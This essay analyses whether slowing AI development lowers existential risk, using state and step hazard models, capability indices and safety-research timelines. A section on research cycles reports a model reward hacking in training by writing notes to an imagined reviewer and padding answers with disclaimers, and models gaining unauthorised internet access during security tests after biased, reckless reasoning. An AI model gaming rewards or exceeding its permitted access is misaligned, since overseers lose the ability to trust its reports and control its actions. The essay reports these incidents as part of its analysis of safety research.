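# Does slowing AI development reduce its risk? Danger per month and danger per unit of capability

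## Two ways to count the risk of building advanced AI

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that surpass the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. Many researchers think the transition from today's systems to these carries some risk of an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Proposals to slow or pause AI development usually rest on the belief that a slower transition would be safer. This belief raises the more general question of whether speed matters if humanity must pass through a dangerous stretch of AI development.

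*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that researchers have put more effort into predicting when advanced AI will arrive than into asking which arrival date would be safest. The safest date depends on how the danger accumulates. We can count the danger by time, where each month spent alongside AI of a given strength adds risk, or by progress, where each gain in what AI can do adds risk. Reaching the same capability more slowly takes more months but involves the same gains, so the two counts can lead to different advice about speed.

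### State risk and step risk

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk is the risk of being in some condition, and it grows with the time people spend there. A step risk is the risk of changing from one condition to another. The reference entry *State vs. step risk* on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, credits Bostrom with the distinction. But the idea had come up before his book, and an earlier version of the entry points to a 2013 essay by Nick Beckstead.

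Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. As long as nobody can deflect a large asteroid, each extra year adds to the total chance that one hits the Earth. This gives people a reason to build a defence early, because one finished in 2029 would give them a year of protection that one finished in 2030 would not.

The creation of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, is the standard example of a step risk because the danger arises when somebody builds the system. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes the expected cumulative risk as rising steeply around the moment of creation and then staying flat, because either the catastrophe has happened or the system is aligned (it has goals that fit human ones) and is powerful enough to prevent later catastrophes. This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that an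 aligned superintelligence could prevent them.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, takes up the distinction in *The Precipice* (2020), where he calls Bostrom's step risk "transition risk". In the rest of this discussion, "transition risk" refers more broadly to the total probability of catastrophe, from either source, during the whole transition from today's AI to highly advanced AI. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described the present era as "a uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey" and compared it to a walk along a narrow ledge. The comparison covers both kinds of risk. The chance of a misstep depends on the number of steps and the care taken over each, while a gust of wind becomes more likely the longer the walk lasts.

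According to the EA Forum entry, a step risk creates no presumption for or against postponing the transition or drawing it out. The danger does not grow just because time passes, so there is no automatic reason to hurry. There is no automatic reason to wait either, since a system that would be deadly in 2030 would be just as deadly in 2060 if nobody had learned anything in between. Speed can still affect the risk, because other things change in the meantime. A thirty-year delay would make the step less dangerous if it were spent on useful safety research, but could make it more dangerous if it ended in a war between the countries building AI.

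Bostrom's view about timing depended on a further judgement. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on the book, he thought the state risks of remaining in a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it. He therefore considered rapid progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable. The estimates in *The Precipice* fit that judgement. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reports that Ord puts all natural existential risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 and unaligned AI at about 1 in 10. These are one philosopher's judgements, since there is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

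*Superintelligence 27* also records an objection from a reader, Kenzi Amodei, based on the "Great Filter", the hypothesis that some obstacle stops nearly all life from growing into a civilisation visible across space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, waiting may be more dangerous than a list of known threats suggests. The objection concerns the size of the state risk, not the distinction between the two kinds of risk. Anyone convinced by it would have a reason to accept a faster transition to advanced AI.

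### Why risk per century can mislead

Ord's figures are probabilities per century. This unit suits asteroids, because the risk they pose is about the same each century, so doubling the period roughly doubles the risk. It works less well when the danger lies in a single transition whose date nobody knows.

Suppose that creating superintelligence carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe and that there are no other risks. A forecaster who sees a one in three chance that superintelligence is created this century will put the century's risk at about 17 percent. Another forecaster, who sees a nine in ten chance, will put it at 45 percent. They agree about how dangerous creating superintelligence is and disagree only about when it will happen. Delaying its creation from 2090 to 2110 would reduce this century's risk to zero without making anyone safer in the long run.

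Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is a mixture of this sort, because it combines the chance that people build such systems this century with the chance that things then go wrong. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes a 2014 survey of experts that separated the two. The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average, respondents gave it an 18 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which is a risk per passage. Judging whether a delay helps requires an estimate of the risk per passage and some idea of how the delay would change it.

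A serious objection to this view is that some inventions create a lasting danger. Nuclear weapons changed the world when they arrived in 1945, but most of their danger comes from living with them rather than from inventing them, and it rises and falls with relations between the nuclear powers. Advanced AI might also create a permanent state risk that no amount of care during the transition would remove.

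The transition to advanced AI has an end only if some stable arrangement can hold the risk very low afterwards. If so, it makes sense to ask how likely humanity is to reach that point. If no such arrangement exists, the risk keeps accumulating, and the speed of the transition matters less than what people do in the years that follow. Even a transition with an end can involve a good deal of state risk, because it takes time. During that time, people live with systems that may be strong enough to help a terrorist or escape their developers' control, but not yet good enough to defend against either danger.

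### From hazard to probability

The statistical idea of a hazard helps us add up danger per month and danger per gain in capability so that we can compare them. A hazard is the rate at which a bad event tends to occur, given that it has not already occurred. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, a world that has survived until now has about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in the coming month.

Hazards add up over time even when they vary. The sum over a period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of at least one catastrophe in the period is

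P = 1 − e^(−H),

where e is about 2.718. At 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The answer falls slightly short of 12 percent because each month's danger applies only to worlds that have survived the months before. Over one year the difference hardly matters. Over ten years H reaches 1.2, which cannot be a probability, and the formula gives about 70 percent.

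State hazard is the danger that accrues for each month spent with AI at a given capability, and step hazard is the danger that accrues for each unit of capability gained. The same formula works for both. Suppose AI gains twelve units of capability at a pace of one unit a month. The risk is about 11 percent whether all the danger is state hazard, at 1 percent a month, or step hazard, at 1 percent a unit, so someone who observed only this one period could not tell the two cases apart.

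If development goes at half the pace, the passage takes two years. Counting danger per month, H doubles to 0.24 and the risk rises to about 21 percent. The risk stays at 11 percent if danger is counted per unit of capability, unless going more slowly also makes each unit safer. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has measured either hazard for AI.

### Measuring capability and pace

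Capability is harder to measure than time because AI systems can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. Any single number for capability is therefore a simplification, but a useful one, because without it there is no way to say how fast development is going. Two attempts at such a number are widely used.

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Individual benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch therefore combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. It uses a statistical fit to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5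 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models of the older type gained 6 points a year. In another Epoch AI analysis, the pace changed in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. In both analyses, the recent pace is a little over one point a month, roughly double the earlier pace. Returning to the pace of 2023 would therefore be a slowdown of about half.

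Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, had the highest score in Epoch's figures from the summer of 2026, at 162.5. Models have improved since then. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 69.9 percent on a coding benchmark, compared with 56.3 percent for Fable 5.1.

The index is less precise than its decimal places make it look. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current pace. Scores for models from before 2023 are even less certain, and existing scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index to include new models and tests.

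The other measure is based on the length of tasks a model can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how quickly the model works. To find the time horizon, METR gives models more than a hundred tasks, estimates how long skilled people take on each, and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success.

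On this measure progress is exponential. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Its previous set of tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days for the same period. The new tasks changed the estimates for individual models even more, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had also affected the measurements.

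The latest models have also begun to exceed the range that the test can measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to check. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

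Whether progress looks steady also depends on the measure. On Epoch's index, the best models have gained about the same number of points each year since late 2024. On METR's trend, the time horizon doubles every 131 days, so going from 8 hours to 16 takes as long as going from one hour to two but adds eight times as many hours. A claim about danger per unit of capability therefore means little until someone chooses the unit, and neither index points nor hours measure danger. A one-point gain could matter a great deal if it was when models learned to deceive their testers, and very little otherwise.

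These measures can show whether development has slowed, but not whether a slowdown makes people safer. The iteration argument for slowing down is that more time at each level of capability lets researchers find and fix more failures before the next level arrives. The overhang argument against it is that chips and better methods accumulate while developers hold back, so progress after the delay is faster and more dangerous.

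## When a slower pace lowers the total risk

A slower transition to advanced AI is safer if what happens during the extra months reduces the danger from capability gains by more than the danger those months add. Comparing the two effects requires a formula that includes both danger per month and danger per unit of capability.

### One equation for state and step hazard

Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) contains such a formula. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a period in which AI capability F rises from 0 to 1, and writes the hazard per month as

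hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F)·v] · e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The formula multiplies k(F) by the pace v to get a monthly figure. If the step hazard is 0.5 per unit and AI gains a tenth of a unit this month, the gain adds 0.05 to the month's hazard. A pause sets v to zero, which removes the step hazard's contribution but leaves the state hazard.

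The factor e^(−S) represents the protection that safety knowledge provides. With no knowledge, S is 0 and the factor is 1, so people face the full hazard. Each 0.69 added to S halves the hazard, whatever its size. Gan treats S as a stock, so methods that researchers develop on today's models keep protecting people from later, stronger ones.

He also assumes that knowledge lowers both kinds of hazard by the same proportion. Real safety work probably lowers them less evenly. For instance, a better test for hidden goals in newly trained models would reduce step hazard but do little to stop criminals from misusing a model already on sale.

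### Counting by capability instead of by month

The cumulative hazard H is easier to compare across speeds if we add up the danger at each level of capability rather than month by month. Every path from 0 to 1 passes through the same levels, but a slower path takes more months.

At a pace of v units a month, a small gain in capability dF takes dF/v months. Multiplying the hazard per month by this time gives the hazard of the small gain:

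[h(F) + k(F)·v] · e^(−S) · dF/v = [h(F)/v + k(F)] · e^(−S) · dF.

The sum over all levels from 0 to 1 is then

H = ∫ [h(F)/v + k(F)] · e^(−S) dF.

Apart from any effect on S, the pace now matters only for the state hazard. Halving the pace doubles h(F)/v and leaves k(F) unchanged, as in the earlier example of twelve units of capability.

If safety research achieves nothing, going more slowly cannot reduce the risk. It raises the risk if there is any state hazard and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Gan proves this for a constant limit on the share of a company's computing power that goes into capability research. He also shows that such a limit still raises the risk if safety research achieves very little.

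Anyone who thinks a slower transition is safer must therefore also assume either that safety knowledge grows with time, so that a slower path reaches each level of capability with better protection, or that a gain in capability is more dangerous when it happens faster.

### Knowledge that grows with time

Some invented figures illustrate how much the growth of safety knowledge can matter. Suppose AI capability rises from 0 to 1 at a steady pace, over either 18 or 36 months. Without any safety knowledge, the step hazard over the whole rise would total 1.0, with every level of capability contributing equally. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under six sets of assumptions.

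| Source of danger | Safety knowledge S | Over 18 months | Over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step hazard only | None | 63% | 63% |
| Step hazard only | Grows by 0.05 a month | 48% | 37% |
| Step hazard only | Rises to 0.9 in line with capability | 48% | 48% |
| Step hazard, plus state hazard of 0.01 a month | None | 69% | 74% |
| Step hazard, plus state hazard of 0.01 a month | Grows by 0.05 a month | 54% | 47% |
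| Step hazard, plus state hazard of 0.01 a month | Rises to 0.9 in line with capability | 54% | 59% |

With only step hazard and no learning, H is 1.0 at either speed, and the probability is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent.

If knowledge, S, grows by 0.05 a month, each month of research reduces all later hazard by about 5 percent. Over a passage of T months, H becomes (1 − e^(−0.05T)) / (0.05T), which is 0.66 for 18 months and 0.46 for 36. The slower path is safer because researchers have more time to work before AI reaches any given level. At the halfway point, S is 0.9 on the 36-month path and 0.45 on the 18-month path.

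Knowledge might instead depend on how far capability has advanced. This would happen if researchers could learn how to make a system safe only by studying that system, and quickly learned everything they could from it. S would then be the same at each capability level no matter how long it took to get there, and slowing down would not reduce the risk.

Over 18 months, both kinds of learning give a risk of 48 percent. They give different risks only at other speeds, so a good record of safety progress at today's pace is not enough to show that a slower pace would be safer. Whether it would be safer also depends on whether the progress came from the time researchers had or from the models they had to study.

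State hazard makes slowing down less attractive in every case. At 0.01 a month, it adds 0.18 to the unprotected hazard over 18 months and 0.36 over 36 months. With monthly learning, the slower path is still safer, but by 7 percentage points instead of 11. With no learning, or with learning tied to capability, the slower path is now more dangerous.

With these figures, taking 36 months instead of 18 reduces the risk only if S grows by more than about 0.017 a month. At that rate, each month of research removes about 1.7 percent of the later hazard. A higher state hazard would raise the threshold. The same comparison can be used at any point to judge whether another month of delay is worthwhile.

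### Steps that are more dangerous when they come faster

The argument so far assumes that the danger of a gain in capability depends on its size and not on how quickly it happens. To drop this assumption, we can replace v in the hazard equation by v^(1+b), where b is the speed sensitivity:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F)·v^(1+b)] · e^(−S).

When we count by capability, the step hazard of each unit becomes k(F)·v^b. If b is zero, the pace cancels out as before. Doubling the pace makes each unit about 41 percent more dangerous if b is 0.5, and twice as dangerous if b is 1. Once b differs from zero, k has to refer to a particular pace, which in the following examples is the pace of the 18-month passage.

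A slower pace can lower the total risk even if nobody uses the extra time to learn. In the earlier case with step hazard only and no learning, the risk was 63 percent at both speeds. With b at 0.5, stretching the passage to 36 months reduces the risk to 51 percent. With b at 1, it falls to 39 percent, or to 21 percent if knowledge also grows by 0.05 a month.

A little speed sensitivity is enough to outweigh a small state hazard. With a state hazard of 0.01 a month and no learning, the two passages are equally dangerous when b is about 0.29, and the slower one is safer when b is higher.

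Even when speed itself is dangerous, slowing down too much can increase the total risk. With b at 1, a state hazard of 0.01 a month and no learning, the cumulative hazard over T months is 0.01T + 18/T. This is lowest at about 42 months, where the risk is 57 percent. Taking ten years would raise the risk to 74 percent, more than the 69 percent for the original 18 months.

Nobody has measured b for AI, but there are reasons to expect it to be above zero. One is that some forms of oversight need a fixed amount of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, would evaluate frontier models before release. If CAISI had not finished by a deadline, developers could release the model anyway. The Institute concludes that the requirement would not be effective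 until CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

Suppose a proper evaluation takes two months. A company that finishes a new model every three months can have each one tested, while a company that finishes one every six weeks will release some untested. At the faster pace, each gain in capability is more dangerous because it came sooner. Slowing from three months to six brings no further benefit in this example, so speed sensitivity may be high over some range of speeds and zero elsewhere.

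Laws can take much longer than evaluations. The United States passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. Four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, there was still no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that companies must report. Both an 18-month passage and a 36-month one would end before such a process finished. A slower pace therefore helps institutions that need a fixed time to respond only if it gives them enough time to finish.

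Speed may also matter more at some levels of capability than at others. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the risk of going too quickly is greater late in the process, when AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. At that stage, companies might need a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected. A single value of b for the whole passage would hide this difference.

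The main reason to think b is close to zero is that the danger may lie in the system itself. In that case, extra time helps only if somebody uses it to notice the problem or prepare for it, as with the system that would be just as deadly in 2060 as in 2030.

The same benefit can also easily be counted twice. If researchers use the extra months to find methods that protect people from later models too, S already includes that benefit. Speed sensitivity should cover only benefits specific to one step, such as a completed evaluation or enough time to withdraw a faulty model before it helps build the next one. After this correction, b may be lower than it first appears.

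### Technological growth and long-run risk

Economists have studied the same question for technology as a whole. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether faster technological development makes humanity more likely to eventually destroy itself. In their model, no level of technology ends the danger for good, so humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for its total over time to remain finite.

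Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology, so all the danger is state hazard. As in the calculation above, faster progress lowers the total risk because the world spends less time at each dangerous level, unless catastrophe is certain at either speed. A permanent halt is the worst choice in this model, because even a small constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. They compare this to returning the world to its condition in 1924, which might be safer at first but would make people repeat the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century.

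The size of the effect depends on how dangerous the skipped years would have been. In one illustration, the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-run survival. A sudden jump equal to ten years of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The result also requires everything that affects safety to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it fails because protection improves with time, however fast technology grows. The hazard in year t is the level of technology divided by (1+t)². If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, which leaves about a 14 percent chance of survival. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. This resembles the case in the table where safety knowledge grows by the month. A result about technology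 in general therefore does not settle the question for AI, because a government might be able to slow AI while research on vaccines or computer security continued at its usual speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "transition risk" to mean danger that comes from development itself. They make this hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta), which is 1 + b in the notation used here. If society takes no precautions in response to the danger, faster progress lowers the total risk when b is below zero, leaves it unchanged when b is zero, and raises it when b is above zero. In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of research, b is zero because each experiment has its own chance of causing a catastrophe, and spreading the experiments out doesn't change the total risk.

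The outcome can change if policy responds to danger. In one model, a planner decides how much consumption society should give up for safety. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so the planner chooses stricter precautions. Faster progress also makes each year more dangerous, which gives the planner another reason to be strict.

Once society is making such sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

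b < β/(γ − 1).

Here β measures how strongly precautions reduce the hazard, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The formula applies when γ is above 1. If β and γ are both 2, the threshold for b is 2. Before society starts making sacrifices, the threshold is zero, as it was without any policy. According to a slide from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's talk on the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), doing experiments faster can lower the total risk because of how policy responds, even if running several at once is riskier than running them one after another.

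The effect of a slower pace on total risk depends largely on whether one precaution can cover several dangers at once. Suppose that halving the risk from an experiment requires society to halve its consumption for as long as the experiment lasts. Running two experiments at the same time then requires one period of sacrifice instead of two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it is reasonable to assume that experiments can share a precaution such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are active. The assumption is not reasonable for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. They describe the effect of speed on transition risk as ambiguous, and say that acceleration would probably not have the same tendency to lower it in other plausible models.

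Good policy is harder to assume for AI. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop their systems. If precautions do not become stricter as progress speeds up, any value of b above zero is again a reason to go more slowly.

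In the model, slowing down also differs from stopping for good. When all the danger comes from development, never taking another step is the safest course because society avoids the later steps, whereas a slowdown only postpones them. Someone who thinks that AI should never surpass human experts can therefore accept that b is zero and still favour a permanent halt, but cannot use the same reasoning to defend reaching the same capabilities more slowly.

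A permanent halt looks much less safe if existing technology is already dangerous. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the lowest-risk growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. As in the example above, where the safest length is 42 months, there is a speed below which waiting adds more risk than taking each step more carefully removes.

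### A scenario for the takeoff period

Gan estimates how much these mechanisms might matter for AI by applying his equation to a scenario covering the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts at almost everything. He counts only an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a catastrophe, so his figures leave out other dangers, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons.

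Some of the scenario's inputs are judgements from the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain and offers its numbers "for the sake of example". Others are Gan's own assumptions, and he calculates the rest so that the model reproduces the project's judgements.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgement |
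| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement |
| Probability if the government caps each company's risk | 40% | Judgement |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
| Division of the hazard at full speed | Half state hazard, half step hazard | Assumption |
| Timing of the hazard | Three quarters in the upper half of the capability range | Assumption |
| Effect of better models on research | Research is 10 times faster at the end, for the same computing power | Assumption |
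| Effect of safety research | Removes 8.3% of later hazard each month | Fitted to the 40% judgement |

In this scenario, the pace of progress rises 28-fold over the 18 months because computing power grows eightfold and better models make research more productive. This happens even though Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to cover the rest.

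Three quarters of the danger therefore falls in the last three months. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, of which about 0.35 accrues in the first 15 months and 1.04 in the last three. The chance of catastrophe is 29 percent in the first 15 months and, if the world survives those, 65 percent in the last three. The hazard rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.20 a month at the end, even after allowing for what safety researchers learn.

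The danger is concentrated because Gan chose to place three quarters of it in the upper half of the capability range, and his assumptions about research speed mean that AI crosses that half in three months. Steadier progress would spread the same danger over a longer period. The full-speed duration is also very uncertain. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

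The value of a slower pace depends most on the figure of 8.3 percent a month, which comes from the judgement that regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, not from any measurement of safety research. In the proposed regime, outside assessors would estimate the risk each company poses and the government would set a limit. Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues at its usual rate and computing power stays constant.

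He then works out how productive the research must be for such a pause to have that effect. If S grows by 0.086 a month, a year adds 1.03 to it and multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. The cumulative hazard of the takeoff period then falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The extra year with the first model adds 0.02, because its state hazard is low. The total of 0.51 gives a probability of 40 percent.

This probably overstates the effect of time alone. The AI Futures Project favours a limit on risk partly because such a limit encourages measures other than slowing down. A company might withdraw a model that tried to pass its own goals on to its successor, or use a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow. If such measures account for some of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, a month of safety research achieves less than the scenario implies. The judgement about regulation could also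 be wrong in either direction.

The scenario sets speed sensitivity to zero, so every benefit of a slower pace comes from safety knowledge. Gan also calculates what happens if safety research produces no such knowledge. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of a company's computing power, down from 50 percent, would stretch the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months and raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The risk rises because, as in the simpler example, the steps are just as dangerous as before and people spend longer with each model.

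The scenario, like the 75 percent judgement it starts from, counts only the danger during the takeoff period. Gan gives a possible justification, which is that AI able to outperform top experts could help align later systems if people still controlled it. If the danger continued after takeoff, the total risk would be higher, but any lasting safety knowledge would also be more valuable.

Many people would put the risk well below 75 percent. Gan cites Samotsvety Forecasting, a group of forecasters who in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The forecast to 2100 is a risk per period, like Ord's 1 in 10, while the 75 percent is a risk per passage, so the two are not directly comparable.

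A slower pace can still reduce the total risk when the starting risk is lower, but the size of the reduction changes. In his paper on competition between AI companies, Gan also considers a full-speed risk of 25 percent. He keeps the productivity of safety research the same, so the 12-month pause reduces the cumulative hazard by the same proportion. The risk falls from 25 to 10 percent, a reduction of 15 percentage points instead of 35.

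## What extra time gives safety research

Gan's scenario assumes that every month of safety research removes the same share of later hazard, but it is not obvious that more time means more progress in safety research. The iteration argument is a reason to think it does, since researchers make AI safer partly by finding failures and fixing them one after another.

### How researchers find and fix a failure

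In this argument, safety research is a cycle. Developers build a system and test it until they find a failure. They then work out why the failure happened, devise a fix, check that it works, and apply it to the next system.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from reinforcement learning that went through most of these steps. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks in software settings called environments and receives a reward when it appears to succeed. Models sometimes collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of this while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training,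 changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

The repair dealt with one training run, but by spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, partly because a person had to decide on each one the automatic checks flagged. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the software that ran them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair.

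Working out why a failure happened can take longer than noticing it. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. A configuration mistake had given the models real internet access, and their written reasoning described the targets as simulated, so the company's first report treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation, after its researchers reran the models from intermediate points with altered evidence and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. A fix based on the first diagnosis would have closed the internet connection but left the models' behaviour unchanged. Even after this study, the researchers could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

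### Which steps need calendar time

More people or more computing power can shorten parts of this cycle, but not every part.

| Step | What people or computing power can speed up | What can still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system | Individual training runs | Stages of training that depend on earlier stages |
| Test it | Many tests at once | Single tests that run for a day or more |
| Find a failure | Searching through records | Failures that appear only in long use or unusual conditions |
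| Understand it | Trying several explanations at once | Experiments whose design depends on the last result |
| Devise a fix | Trying several fixes at once | Rebuilding software that other teams rely on |
| Check that it holds | Repeating known tests | Outside review, and watching for the failure to return |
| Carry it to the next system | Applying the same method again | Learning whether it still works on a different model |

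Computing power helps most clearly with searching. After the July incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million records the scan flagged. No human staff could have read them all. AI can also help with testing. Petri, a tool described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, uses AI agents to create test environments for other models.

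Faster testing helps less when nobody has thought of the right test. Anthropic got no warning of the July incidents from its checks before release, because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Its first search for incidents covered about 141,000 records but missed others. The company discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, and the missing records contained another incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

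Adding reviewers does not help much if they make the wrong decisions. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use for longer.

Outside review also takes time, since reviewers need access to records and staff before they can start. METR's agreement to investigate the Anthropic incidents runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Institutions take even longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that democratic legislation takes time and should ideally rest on public deliberation, which a race makes harder by encouraging companies to keep secrets. No technical advance would by itself produce an agreement between the United States and China to prevent a war over AI.

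Slow steps limit how much extra labour can shorten a research cycle. Suppose, for illustration, that a cycle takes ten weeks, with six weeks of work that extra labour can speed up and four weeks of unavoidable waiting. Ten times as much labour would cut the six weeks to about four days and the whole cycle to 4.6 weeks. No amount of labour could bring it below four weeks. In computing, this limit is known as Amdahl's law.

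A company that finishes a new model every 12 weeks could then complete two cycles on each model, or five if it finished models half as often. If AI made capability research ten times faster as well, a new model might arrive before researchers had finished one cycle on the last. Capability research also has slow steps, such as long training runs, so the outcome depends on which kind of research has more of them.

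### The case for more time at each level

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, makes the most general version of the argument in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He argues that safety progress takes time, and that developers will fail if they do not have enough time at each stage to make sure that the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity. He expects AI to do much of the safety research, since human researchers are "too scarce and slow", but thinks that the amount of time those AI systems have will still matter.

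In the hazard equation, every addition to safety knowledge helps. Carlsmith's version differs a little because it has a threshold. If making the next system safe takes ten months and the developer has six, two more months would not be enough, but four would. Nobody knows in advance where the threshold lies, so each extra month raises the chance of having passed it, and the expected benefit of time again looks gradual.

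Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine how racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, affects safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, each model stays at the frontier for half as long, so researchers can do less with it before its successor arrives. These losses add up across every level of capability, so researchers know less about safety when they reach the most dangerous systems.

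Their conclusion holds if a month of work with a given model is equally productive at both speeds of development. They acknowledge that safety research may need stronger models to study or to use as assistants, in which case slower development would slow safety research too. They answer in part that many of the dangers also require laws and agreements, which do not depend on better models in the same way.

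They also argue that extra time is valuable even without new discoveries. Much safety research involves evaluating how dangerous a system is. Finding that a model is unsafe does little good if the developer is under too much pressure to release it. A company under less pressure can act on the results of its existing tests.

Deliberately slowing AI used to receive much less attention. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, wrote that people worried about extinction from AI had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea, although they were willing to attempt extremely ambitious technical projects. She replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium. They used the pause to produce guidelines that prohibited certain experiments and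 outlasted the moratorium.

Grace also recorded the objection that safety work may be most useful just before dangerous AI arrives. The best plan would then be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, stop, and do the safety work at that point. Anyone who accepts this can still agree that extra time helps, but would save it for later.

### Would researchers use the extra months?

Extra time helps little if nobody is working on the problem. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. How much a slower pace would help AI safety therefore depends on what limits the research now.

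If safety research mainly lacks skilled researchers, extra time substitutes for hiring, as long as the existing researchers stay on safety work. Fifty researchers working for two years put in as many years of labour as a hundred working for one, and they can also build on their own earlier results.

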